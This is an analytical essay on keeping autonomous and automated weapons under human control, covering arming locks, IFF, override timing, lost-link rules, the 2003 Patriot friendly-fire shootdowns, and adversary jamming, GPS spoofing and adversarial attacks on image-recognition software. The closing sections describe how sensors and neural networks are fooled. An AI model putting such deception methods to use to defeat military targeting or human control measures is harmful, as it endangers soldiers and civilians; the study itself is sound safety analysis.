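Two-person rules and arming keys act on the first condition by keeping the weapon unarmed until the right people agree. American crews of land-based nuclear missiles, for example, must turn their launch keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. This stops one disloyal or confused officer, but not two working together or a commander whom both obey. A key alone offers less protection. Until 1998 the Royal Air Force had nuclear bombs that one person could arm with a key much like a bicycle lock's, and it relied on the keyholders' discipline. On a base that expects missiles at any hour, the crew would have to leave the key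 in the gun, so the key would offer no protection.

### Why drones seldom have nuclear-style locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The United States developed these locks around 1960, when it had stationed many nuclear weapons in allied countries, some guarded by only a few American soldiers. President Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit them to those weapons in 1962. In later versions, the lock blocks the electrical signals that arm the warhead until someone enters a code of several digits, and it disables the weapon after a few wrong attempts. Designers bury the lock deep inside the warhead, so anyone who tries to bypass it is likely to ruin the weapon first.

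A PAL should prevent anyone who has the weapon but not the code from setting off a nuclear explosion with it, even with time and tools. A thief, a mutinous guard or an ally who has changed sides should therefore be unable to meet the first condition. A PAL cannot stop someone who has the code from using it when they shouldn't, prevent a mistake in choosing the target, or call back a bomb that has already left the aircraft.

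Few conventional weapons have anything comparable, partly because a code takes time to send and enter. Leaders who order a nuclear strike usually have that time, but the crew of a Phalanx has only a few seconds. If the gun had a lock, the crew would have to unlock it at the start of their watch and leave it unlocked, so during the watch it would be no safer than a gun without one.

Code locks are harder to manage on cheap weapons because there are so many of them. An army that uses thousands of drones a week would have to give codes to thousands of pilots, any of whom might lose them, sell them or reveal them under interrogation. A lock in a small drone's flight computer would also achieve little, because a soldier who captures the drone can remove the explosive and wire it to a new detonator. Finally, the lock can fail or someone can mistype the code. Governments accept that risk with nuclear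 weapons because unauthorised use would be so terrible, but a platoon under attack may reasonably prefer a drone that works without a code.

These arguments are weaker for larger weapons that stand idle most of the time. A crew could unlock a store of long-range attack drones once per mission without losing much. The lock would protect the drones from thieves and from intruders who reached the control console, though an officer who held the codes could still misuse the weapons.

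### Identifying friends and stopping an engagement

Once the weapon is active, identification is the main way to keep friendly aircraft off the target list. The U.S. Army distinguishes two methods. Positive identification uses what an observer or sensor can learn about the aircraft itself, such as its appearance or its response to an IFF query. Procedural identification uses the aircraft's location, altitude and heading at a given time. The Army prefers positive identification but expects units to combine the two.

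An air-defence battery's computer marks an aircraft as friendly if its transponder returns a valid identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Many small drones have no transponder, and an aircraft's transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. Such failures have contributed to deaths in combat.

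Procedural identification can help when IFF fails. The U.S. Air Force describes a base defence zone as the airspace around a base within reach of its short-range weapons, with fixed procedures for entering, leaving and identifying oneself. A pilot whose transponder has failed can still show that he is friendly by flying the agreed route. This doesn't work if his aircraft is so badly damaged that he has to take the shortest way home, and an enemy who learns the route can also fly it.

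The American system built around the Centurion gun uses software and a person as two separate checks. Its radars track nearby friendly aircraft, and its software marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each one. An operator then verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar bomb and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the engagement. Scharre considers this close to the best arrangement, because software tracks aircraft more reliably than people do and a person can react to something the programmers did not foresee.

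An operator's check on the software helps most when the two fail for different reasons. If each fails to recognize one friendly aircraft in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both will fail on only one in 10,000. But if the operator's screen shows the same faulty radar track that the software used, he will probably make the same mistake, and the combined rate will stay close to one in a hundred. Checking a separate sensor, such as a camera, therefore helps more than looking at the radar again.

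Stop commands act on the fourth condition. American air-defence crews distinguish an order to cease fire, which lets missiles already in the air continue to their targets, from an emergency order to hold fire, which requires crews to try to stop those missiles too. The second order works only if the weapon can still be stopped or diverted. An operator cannot recall a shell, but can sometimes divert a guided weapon seconds before impact. Scharre recounts an American air strike in Serbia on 17 April 1999, in which an officer was steering a bomb by video towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and he saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the bomb into an empty field.

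The officer needed a working camera, a working radio link and enough time to understand the picture. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, analyse AI systems in general this way, as loops made up of a controller, sensors, actuators and the delays between them. They emphasise that control can fail even when every component works as designed. In a weapon, an accurate display might run two seconds late, or the operator might press a working stop button after the missile has hit.

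A crew beside its weapon can stop it by hand. Scharre notes that the supervised weapons in service in 2016 were on ships, vehicles and bases, where people on site communicated with them by wire and could physically disable them. Remote operators can stop a weapon only through software, which an attacker may have disabled.

Remote weapons therefore need a way to tell genuine orders from false ones. In the usual method, the operator's console and the weapon share a secret key. The console uses the key to calculate a short code from the text of each order and sends the code with the order. The weapon repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the codes differ. A counter or time stamp in the message lets the weapon reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again. This check, called authentication, blocks false instructions, which are part of the third condition. It does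 not stop someone who has stolen the key, or an insider, whose orders are genuine. It also does not help if a jammer blocks a genuine order to stop.

### How many targets one person can veto

An override is useful only if someone has time to use it. Consider an illustration with round numbers. A base's radar detects an attack drone at a distance of 3,000 metres, and the defenders must stop it before it comes within 500 metres. The drone flies at 50 metres a second, so the time available is

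(3,000 m − 500 m) ÷ 50 m/s = 50 seconds.

An operator who needs 10 seconds to judge each drone can judge five before they reach the 500-metre line. If twenty arrive together, the other fifteen will reach it before he has looked at them.

If the operator is in the loop, meaning he has to approve each shot, the weapon does not fire at the fifteen drones he has no time to check, and they get through to the base. If he is on the loop, meaning he can only veto shots, the weapon fires at all fifteen, including any friendly drone among them.

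For a missile at 300 metres a second, the same calculation gives

(3,000 m − 500 m) ÷ 300 m/s = 8.3 seconds,

which is not enough for even one decision. The radar would have to detect the missile at 3,500 metres to leave time for one, and at 15,500 metres to leave time for five.

Both results somewhat overstate what the operator can do. The defenders must *stop* the drone by 500 metres, and an interceptor needs time to reach it. If the interceptor takes 10 seconds, the operator has only 40 seconds left for judging and can handle four drones. He also has to choose a weapon. In the U.S. Army's sequence for dealing with drones, the "decide" step includes both whether to engage and how.

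Four operators could judge all twenty drones in time if they divided them up without confusion. A radar that detected the drones at 10,500 metres would give one operator the 200 seconds he needs to judge them all. One operator could also manage if the drones arrived ten seconds apart, because he would finish with each before the next was due, but an attacker will try to send them together.

The ten seconds can vary with the task. An operator who only has to confirm that an object is a mortar bomb and that the sky around it is clear can probably answer faster than one who must tell a friendly quadcopter from an enemy one. He could also make one decision for a whole group, such as by letting the weapon engage everything in a sector he knows is empty of friendly aircraft. He can then manage twenty targets, but he is judging whether the sector is safe to fire into and no longer examines each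 target. Against fast missiles, there is often time only for this kind of human decision, and the crew has to make it before the attack starts.

### What a weapon does after losing contact

When a drone loses its radio link, it follows an instruction that someone wrote before launch. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Behaviour | How it prevents harm | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | Takes the weapon away from its targets | It brings a live warhead back to its own side; false navigation signals can send it elsewhere |
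| Land or crash in a safe place | Ends the search for targets | The enemy may recover it; the place may no longer be safe |
| Self-destruct | Leaves no armed weapon | The explosion may hurt friendly troops below; the mechanism may fail |
| Carry on to a target a person has already selected | Prevents it from choosing new targets | Friendly troops may have reached the target since launch |
| Carry on and select new targets | Does not prevent harm after launch; depends entirely on earlier limits and on recognition | Any error in recognition can lead to an attack that nobody can stop |

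Scharre sorts these rules into three groups by how much force they allow. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already authorised, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" drone may attack new targets as well. Despite its name, a fail-safe drone can kill someone after losing contact. A fail-dangerous drone particularly endangers its own side, because it could mistake friendly soldiers coming to recover it for attackers.

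A 2012 Department of Defense directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles not select new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 version dropped this rule. The omission probably matters less than it seems, because a drone designed to select new targets after losing contact counts as autonomous and would normally need approval from senior officials.

### Keeping or cutting the radio link

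Whether to use a radio link is the central trade-off in controlling autonomous weapons at a distance. A link lets an operator correct a mistake, but an enemy can jam it or try to send false orders through it. A weapon without a link resists jamming and cannot receive false orders by radio, but nobody can recall it. This trade-off hardly affects a gun on a ship or a base, which can use a cable. A few drones also trail a fibre-optic cable, which resists jamming but limits their range and can snag or break.

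A little arithmetic helps to show when the link makes a weapon safer for its own side. Let *f* be the chance on each mission that the weapon goes wrong by itself and threatens friendly troops. Let *s* be the chance that an override then works, and let *h* be the extra chance that an enemy uses the link to turn the weapon on its own side. Without a link, the chance of harm is *f*. With a link, it is roughly *f*(1 − *s*) + *h*. The link therefore reduces the danger if

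*f* × *s* > *h*.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the weapon goes wrong once in 200 missions and that, because of jamming, the override works only half the time. The link then prevents harm once in 400 missions, and it is worth having if enemies take over the weapon less often than that. Whether the link is worth having can change during a war, because jamming lowers *s* and an enemy who discovers a weakness in the link can suddenly raise *h* for every weapon of that type.

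Scharre argues that fear of hacking is a poor reason to give up the communications link. Cutting it closes one way in, but an enemy can still introduce malicious software during maintenance, for instance on a USB drive, and the operator would then have no way to retake control. In 2016 Scharre also suggested that a person in a nearby vehicle might stay in the loop through a short-range, jam-resistant link. The argument for keeping a link is persuasive where the link usually works, but on the front in Ukraine, drones often lose contact in the last seconds before impact. A link adds much less there because the override is most likely to fail just when the operator can see that the target is wrong.

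Using the link for only part of the flight is a partial remedy. The U.S. Army warns that an enemy may send a drone along a programmed route with its link disconnected and restore contact over the target, which reduces the risk to the drone's operator. A force could use the same method to give an enemy less time to attack the link while still letting a person approve the strike. But nobody could recall the drone for most of the flight, and jamming over the target would also prevent that approval.

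Short missions are a more dependable remedy because they reduce the danger whether or not the link works. If a drone can search for only five minutes, friendly troops have little time to wander into its area and a fault has little time to cause harm. However, the operators must already know roughly where the target is, and long-endurance weapons like Harpy are designed for cases where they do not.

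Designers can also make the weapon safe by default, so that it stays armed only while it keeps receiving a valid signal that renews its permission to attack. If the enemy jams the signal, the permission runs out and the weapon disarms itself. With a weapon that stays armed until told to stop, jamming would endanger friendly troops by blocking that order. Designers could further restrict the link to permission and orders to stop, so that it cannot carry new targets. An enemy who took over the link could then stop the attack or keep it going, but could not redirect it.

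If drones disarmed whenever they lost contact, a single jammer could defeat every one that came near it. Ukrainian engineers adopted last-mile guidance to prevent this, and an army in Ukraine's position is unlikely to accept a rule that makes its drones vulnerable to jamming again.

A compromise is to change the rule for lost contact according to the drone's location. The drone could stay unarmed and land if it lost contact over its own side's territory, then arm itself after crossing the front line and continue to its target even if jammed. It would be unarmed where friendly troops are most numerous, and the enemy could seldom force it to land by jamming it, because most jamming would come after the crossing. The rule would still depend on an accurate position, and false navigation signals that placed the drone across the line too early would cause it to arm itself over the troops who had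 launched it.

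## Weapons that fire on their own side by mistake

The best evidence that an automated weapon can kill its own side comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft within two weeks, killing three airmen. No one had hacked the batteries or meant to hit friendly aircraft. Several official inquiries followed, so the public record shows how the software classified the aircraft and how the crews responded.

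Patriot's task in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. In each shootdown, the system reported one of these two kinds of missile where there was only a friendly jet.

### The British Tornado

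Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its crew were following the published speeds and heights for the return. The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed him and his navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, describes the events involving both the aircraft and the Patriot crew.

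The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a query to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF query. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Patriot's programmers had based its description of an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide rather than the few that Iraq might own, and the description was so broad that a Tornado coming in to land matched it.

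The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was working apart from its headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves after accepting a wrong classification from software.

The crew could have waited, and the inquiry found that if they had, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. American investigators concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

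### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. He fired a HARM, a radar-homing missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, as Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported at the time.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising the battery when it locked on to the jet. But StrategyPage cites no source for this, and the Defense Science Board's summary does not mention it.

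In this incident, an automated Patriot battery aimed its targeting radar at a friendly pilot, who could not tell whether a missile would follow and fired at the battery. His was the only shot. Other pilots had the same worry, which was reasonable in 2003. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, describes how aircrew feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

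### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone brought a launcher to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this precaution failed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's effort to improve its crews' vigilance after the shootdowns.

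On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but there was no missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, but found White's jet instead and killed him.

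Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests how this could happen. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If two similar radars track the same aircraft, one may pick up the other's pulse and calculate the wrong distance. An error of 100 microseconds would shift the object's apparent position by 15 km, and a series of such errors could look like the path of a missile. Postol calls this an informed guess, but *Machine Failing* (2024) also attributes the shootdown to "ghost tracks" of this kind.

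If that explanation is right, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed, because the two batteries may have created the false track together. A commander would normally take two reports of the same missile as a sign that it was real.

The standby rule was a reasonable safeguard, since it kept the weapon from firing until a person acted. It failed because the order that armed the launcher also fired it if it was in automatic mode. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, and suspects the launch crew never knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

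The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get that permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### What the investigations found

Patriot was also very good at its main job, stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine such engagements, of which eight succeeded and one probably did. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. With the two friendly aircraft that Patriot hit, the total is eleven engagements, about 18% of them friendly fire. *Machine Failing* gives three in twelve, or 25%, but it includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot launched nothing.

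The board blamed much of the trouble on encrypted IFF, which "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". The Army had also set up Patriot for heavy missile attacks, with largely automatic operation and crews who trusted the software, but the war in Iraq involved few missiles and a great many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

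Hawley traces this mismatch to the 1970s. Patriot's designers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. Lower down, the sky is more crowded and the radar picture more ambiguous. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but changed its mind after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991. It then cut crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

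Hawley's main conclusion is that people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators lose track of the situation when they have little to do, and need time to catch up when something goes wrong. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. The Army has since taught crews to question the system, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

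*Machine Failing*, by contrast, argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot, and that the Army should have involved them much earlier, while contractors were still designing the software. The design was certainly at fault, but better training might well have prevented either shootdown, even with the same software. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and the inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. In White's case, a tactical director who remembered the mode could have kept the launchers on standby.

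### Why a rare error can cause many of the alarms

A low error rate offers less protection than it seems to when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an air-defence system examines 10,000 friendly tracks and 10 hostile ones, and misclassifies one track in 1,000 of either kind. It will flag about

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 friendly tracks

as hostile, along with

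10 × 0.999 = 9.99 hostile tracks.

The share of flagged tracks that are friendly is therefore

10 ÷ (10 + 9.99) ≈ 50%.

About half of the system's alarms are false, so firing at every one would destroy about as many friends as enemies. An operator who hears that the system is right 999 times in 1,000 will still be inclined to trust an alarm.

Now suppose that the enemy launches a mass attack, with 1,000 hostile tracks among the same 10,000 friendly ones. The system still flags 10 friendly tracks, but it also flags 999 hostile ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are false. Automatic fire is far easier to justify in this case, even with the same software, so crews should not leave a weapon in the same mode before, during and after a raid.

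The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles in Iraq at about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, if a system mistook one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, four out of five of its alarms would be false. Patriot shot down only two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, and its error rate per track was probably lower because many sorties would have come within view of several batteries. Even so, nearly a fifth of its engagements hit friendly aircraft. To keep false alarms to 1% of the total, a system could misclassify only about one friendly track in 400,000.

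### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 during a live-fire exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla. The gun, an Oerlikon GDF-005, has two 35 mm barrels and can be aimed by a radar and a computer. A military spokesman said soon afterwards that the gun seemed to have jammed and then fired uncontrollably. Some press reports called it a robot cannon, and commentators speculated about a software fault.

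South African media reported in early 2008 that the official explanation was a mechanical failure. A small pin in the gun had reportedly sheared, which let the gun swing beyond its safe limits and fire along the line of neighbouring guns. If so, the barrels pointed at the soldiers because a part broke, not because the gun had selected them as targets.

Lohatla is therefore weak evidence about autonomy, although writers often cite it in that debate. It would be a failure of autonomy only if the gun's sensors and computer had picked out the soldiers, or something near them, as a target. Investigators could test this by checking whether the gun was under computer control and what aiming commands it had received. A fixed metal stop that keeps the barrels from turning towards friendly positions would help whether the bad movement came from software or a broken pin.

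### Three American jets over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which were facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service was listing the jets as friendly-fire losses by September.

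Later reports pointed to a Kuwaiti pilot, although many people first assumed that a missile battery on the ground was responsible, as the term "air defences" suggests. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites officials' preliminary findings that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, adds that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six American troops at a port.

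Central Command declined to confirm that a Kuwaiti aircraft was involved. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) reports that investigators were also examining whether ground-based systems had played a part. A ground controller or a faulty IFF system could have misled the pilot, but so far this is speculation. The friendly fire is well established, but nothing published shows that an automatic system chose the targets. If the reports about the pilot are right, he chose them himself, and the missiles he fired were at most semi-autonomous.

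### One error in many weapons

The Patriot air defense system killed three people on its own side in 2003, and commanders had time to change the rules after each shootdown. Scharre argues that a future failure could be far worse, because autonomous weapons can repeat an error many times before anyone intervenes. He calls the extreme case, in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces, "mass fratricide".

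His argument begins with the time between a weapon's first error and a person's correction. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can notice an error before approving the next attack, but an autonomous weapon keeps going. The number of wrong attacks is then roughly

*n* × *r* × *t*,

where *n* is the number of weapons with the fault, *r* is how many attacks each makes per minute, and *t* is the number of minutes before someone stops them. The total cannot exceed the ammunition they carry. If 50 armed drones with the same fault each attacked once every two minutes, and their commander needed six minutes to understand the problem and stop them, they could make 150 wrong attacks.

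The other part of the argument is that identical drones can share a fault and all fail at once. If 100 human operators each have an independent one in 100 chance of attacking a friendly unit during a battle, one of them will do so on average, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in a million. Now suppose 100 identical drones replace them, with a one in 100 chance that the battle triggers a fault in every drone. The average is still one wrong attack per battle if each drone attacks once, so a commander who looked only at the average would miss that in one battle out of 100, all the drones attack friendly forces.

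Scharre accepts that testing and training can reduce the danger but doubts they can remove it. This seems right for drones that search large areas. The remaining danger is less worrying with a single gun on a ship, because the crew can cut its power and its magazine empties in seconds.

People's errors are not fully independent either. The Army trained all its Patriot crews to trust the software, so many of them probably shared the same bad habit. If the reports from Kuwait are correct, one pilot made the same mistake three times within a short period. But software can repeat an error on a larger scale, because a pilot can repeat one only until his missiles run out and cannot instantly pass it on to every other pilot in the air force. Once engineers find a software fault, though, they can correct it in every weapon, which is much harder to do with a habit.

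There is no confirmed case of mass fratricide by autonomous weapons. Scharre's argument is a forecast based on how such systems work, and too few have been deployed without supervision so far to give much evidence for or against it.

### The record of people

Soldiers have always killed their own comrades by mistake, so the problem is not unique to autonomous weapons. On the same day as the Tornado shootdown, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004), investigators blamed poor communications and a changed battle plan, and concluded that the pilots had acted appropriately on what they knew. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq.

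In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's inquiry found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Patriot crews had similar problems in 2003.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire at the wrong place, and two of his own men were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he still opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat. He is more open to autonomous weapons in the air and at sea, where he expects less clutter. The Patriot cases are a reason for some caution about this, since clutter in the airspace over Kuwait and Iraq twice caused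 the software to fail.

Automatic defences also save friendly lives. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, more than nine times the number killed in the two shootdowns of 2003. *Machine Failing* traces the failure to a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. If automatic mode stopped even one missile in 2003 that would otherwise have hit a similar barracks, it saved more lives than the shootdowns took. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm crews who had to approve each shot.

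Neither list of cases shows whether automatic weapons are safer than people. Automatic systems tend to get the fastest and hardest targets, and nobody knows how many errors crews would have made in their place. Counting mistakes per shot is also misleading, because the result depends on how many enemies happened to attack. A fair comparison would give both the same attacks and the same friendly traffic, and count two things: friendly people whom the defence killed, and friendly people who died because it failed to stop an attack. Automatic operation would be safer on average if

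*F*(auto) + *L*(auto) < *F*(crew) + *L*(crew),

where *F* stands for deaths from friendly fire and *L* for deaths from attacks that got through.

Armed forces could run much of this comparison in simulators, using recorded radar tracks from real operations. They could replay the same raids with the system in automatic mode, with a crew who can veto shots, and with a crew who must approve each one. Some runs would need silent transponders, false missile tracks and missing communications, since these caused the deaths in 2003. Others would need long quiet periods, because a crew that expects an attack every few minutes will be more alert than one in the twenty-third hour of a shift. The testers would have to report the worst runs as well as the average, because the shared fault Scharre describes might appear in only one run in 100.

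## Deception, takeover and capture by an adversary

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 happened without enemy interference. An enemy could try to cause similar errors, or take control of a weapon and fire it at the force that owns it. There is no publicly known case of an enemy hijacking an autonomous weapon and killing its operators with it. Armed forces would have good reason to keep such an event secret, so the lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that it has never happened.

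Enemies have jammed, misled, captured and copied weapons, and journalists often call all of this "hacking". The danger to the owners depends on which of these the enemy has done.

| Action | What the attacker gains | What can happen to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The weapon loses its radio link or its position | They usually just lose the weapon |
| Deceiving navigation or sensors | The weapon acts on false information | It may attack them, if the deception makes them match its target |
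| Taking over the command link | The attacker gives the orders | The attacker can aim it at them, within its range and built-in limits |
| Tampering through suppliers or training data | A hidden fault or way in, perhaps in every weapon of that type | The weapon may fail; in principle it could attack them |
| Capturing hardware | The weapon itself and knowledge of its design | The attacker can fire it, or a copy, at them |

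### Jamming

A jammer drowns out the radio signals that a weapon needs. The person using the jammer doesn't need to know the weapon's codes or understand its software, so jamming is the easiest of the five and probably the most common. In May 2023, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and blamed much of this on Russian electronic warfare.

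Jamming also makes weapons that steer by satellite navigation less accurate. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur artillery shell hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming.

A shell that misses because of jamming could hit friendly troops by chance, but the jammer's operator cannot steer it towards them. Jamming is more dangerous to the weapon's owners when it blocks an order to stop, or when the weapon is programmed to return after losing contact and still carries a live warhead.

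### False positions

A satellite navigation receiver works out where it is from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. In "spoofing", an attacker transmits imitation signals with the wrong timing, so the receiver calculates a false position. If a drone's receiver places it 5 km east of where it really is, the drone will end up 5 km west of its destination.

An attacker can make a drone miss just by pushing it off course, but making it hit a particular unit on its own side requires knowing where the drone is going and where the unit is, and keeping up the deception until impact.

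Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin showed in June 2012 that spoofing can move a real aircraft. They sent false signals to a small helicopter drone hovering in New Mexico. The autopilot reacted as though the drone were climbing and made it drop towards the ground until a safety pilot took over. The drone relied on the open civilian signal, but military receivers can use an encrypted one that is much harder to imitate.

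The best-known claim of a hijacked drone concerns an RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone that had been flying from Afghanistan. Iran displayed it almost intact in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's links and then fed it false positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials said it had malfunctioned.

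The Iranian account would explain why the drone was in such good condition, but the drone might also have survived if it lost contact and came down gently under its autopilot. For the Iranian account to be true, the specialists would have had to imitate the encrypted signal or make the drone fall back on the civilian one, and Iran has never published data that would let outsiders check this. Iran certainly captured the drone, but how it did so remains uncertain. Even on Iran's account, its specialists landed an unarmed aircraft and did not aim it at anyone.

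There is better evidence from Ukraine that spoofing can divert armed drones in large numbers. On the night of 25 November 2024, Russia launched 188 drones. Ukraine's air force said it shot down 76 and lost track of about 95, mostly because of electronic warfare. It said another five flew towards Belarus, Russia's ally. Nobody outside the air force can tell how many of the lost drones received false positions and how many were jammed or broke down. The five that flew towards Belarus are probably the closest public examples of armed drones turned back towards their own side. However, the Ukrainians seem to have been diverting them away from Ukrainian cities, and there is no sign that they were aiming them at Russian or Belarusian troops.

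### False targets

An autonomous weapon chooses its target using data from its own sensors, so an attacker can also mislead it with false readings, without sending it any orders.

A much simplified piece of image-recognition software shows why small changes can have large effects. The software multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight it has learned, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is high enough. Suppose that the image has a million pixels, that a typical weight is 0.001 in size, and that someone alters each pixel by 0.01, or 1% of full brightness. If the alterations are random, they mostly cancel out, and the total shifts by about

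0.01 × 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 0.01.

If each alteration goes in the direction that raises the total, they all add up, and the shift is

0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10.

The second shift is a thousand times larger, although a person would see almost the same picture. Real networks are more complicated, but they have the same weakness.

In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) describes a toy turtle whose markings led a neural network to label it a rifle. He notes that such attacks are easiest for someone who can inspect the network, but that an attacker can also find them by testing it from outside. He advises armed forces to keep such networks out of target selection until researchers have solved the problem.

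On a battlefield the attacker cannot edit the pixels in a drone's camera, and has to put markings on real objects that the drone will see from changing distances and angles. Tests outside the laboratory have had mixed results:

- Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The software they were attacking misread the sign in about 85% of the video frames.
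- Du and colleagues (2022) placed printed patches on and around cars and photographed them from above. The patches made the cars much harder for software to detect, but light, weather and distance affected how well they worked.
- Wang and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the sign-reading systems of commercial cars. Some worked every time on particular systems, but most did far worse than the earlier research suggested, partly because the cars remembered a sign once they had detected it.

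People can also fool software without any mathematics. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach an AI-equipped camera trained to spot people walking. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight.

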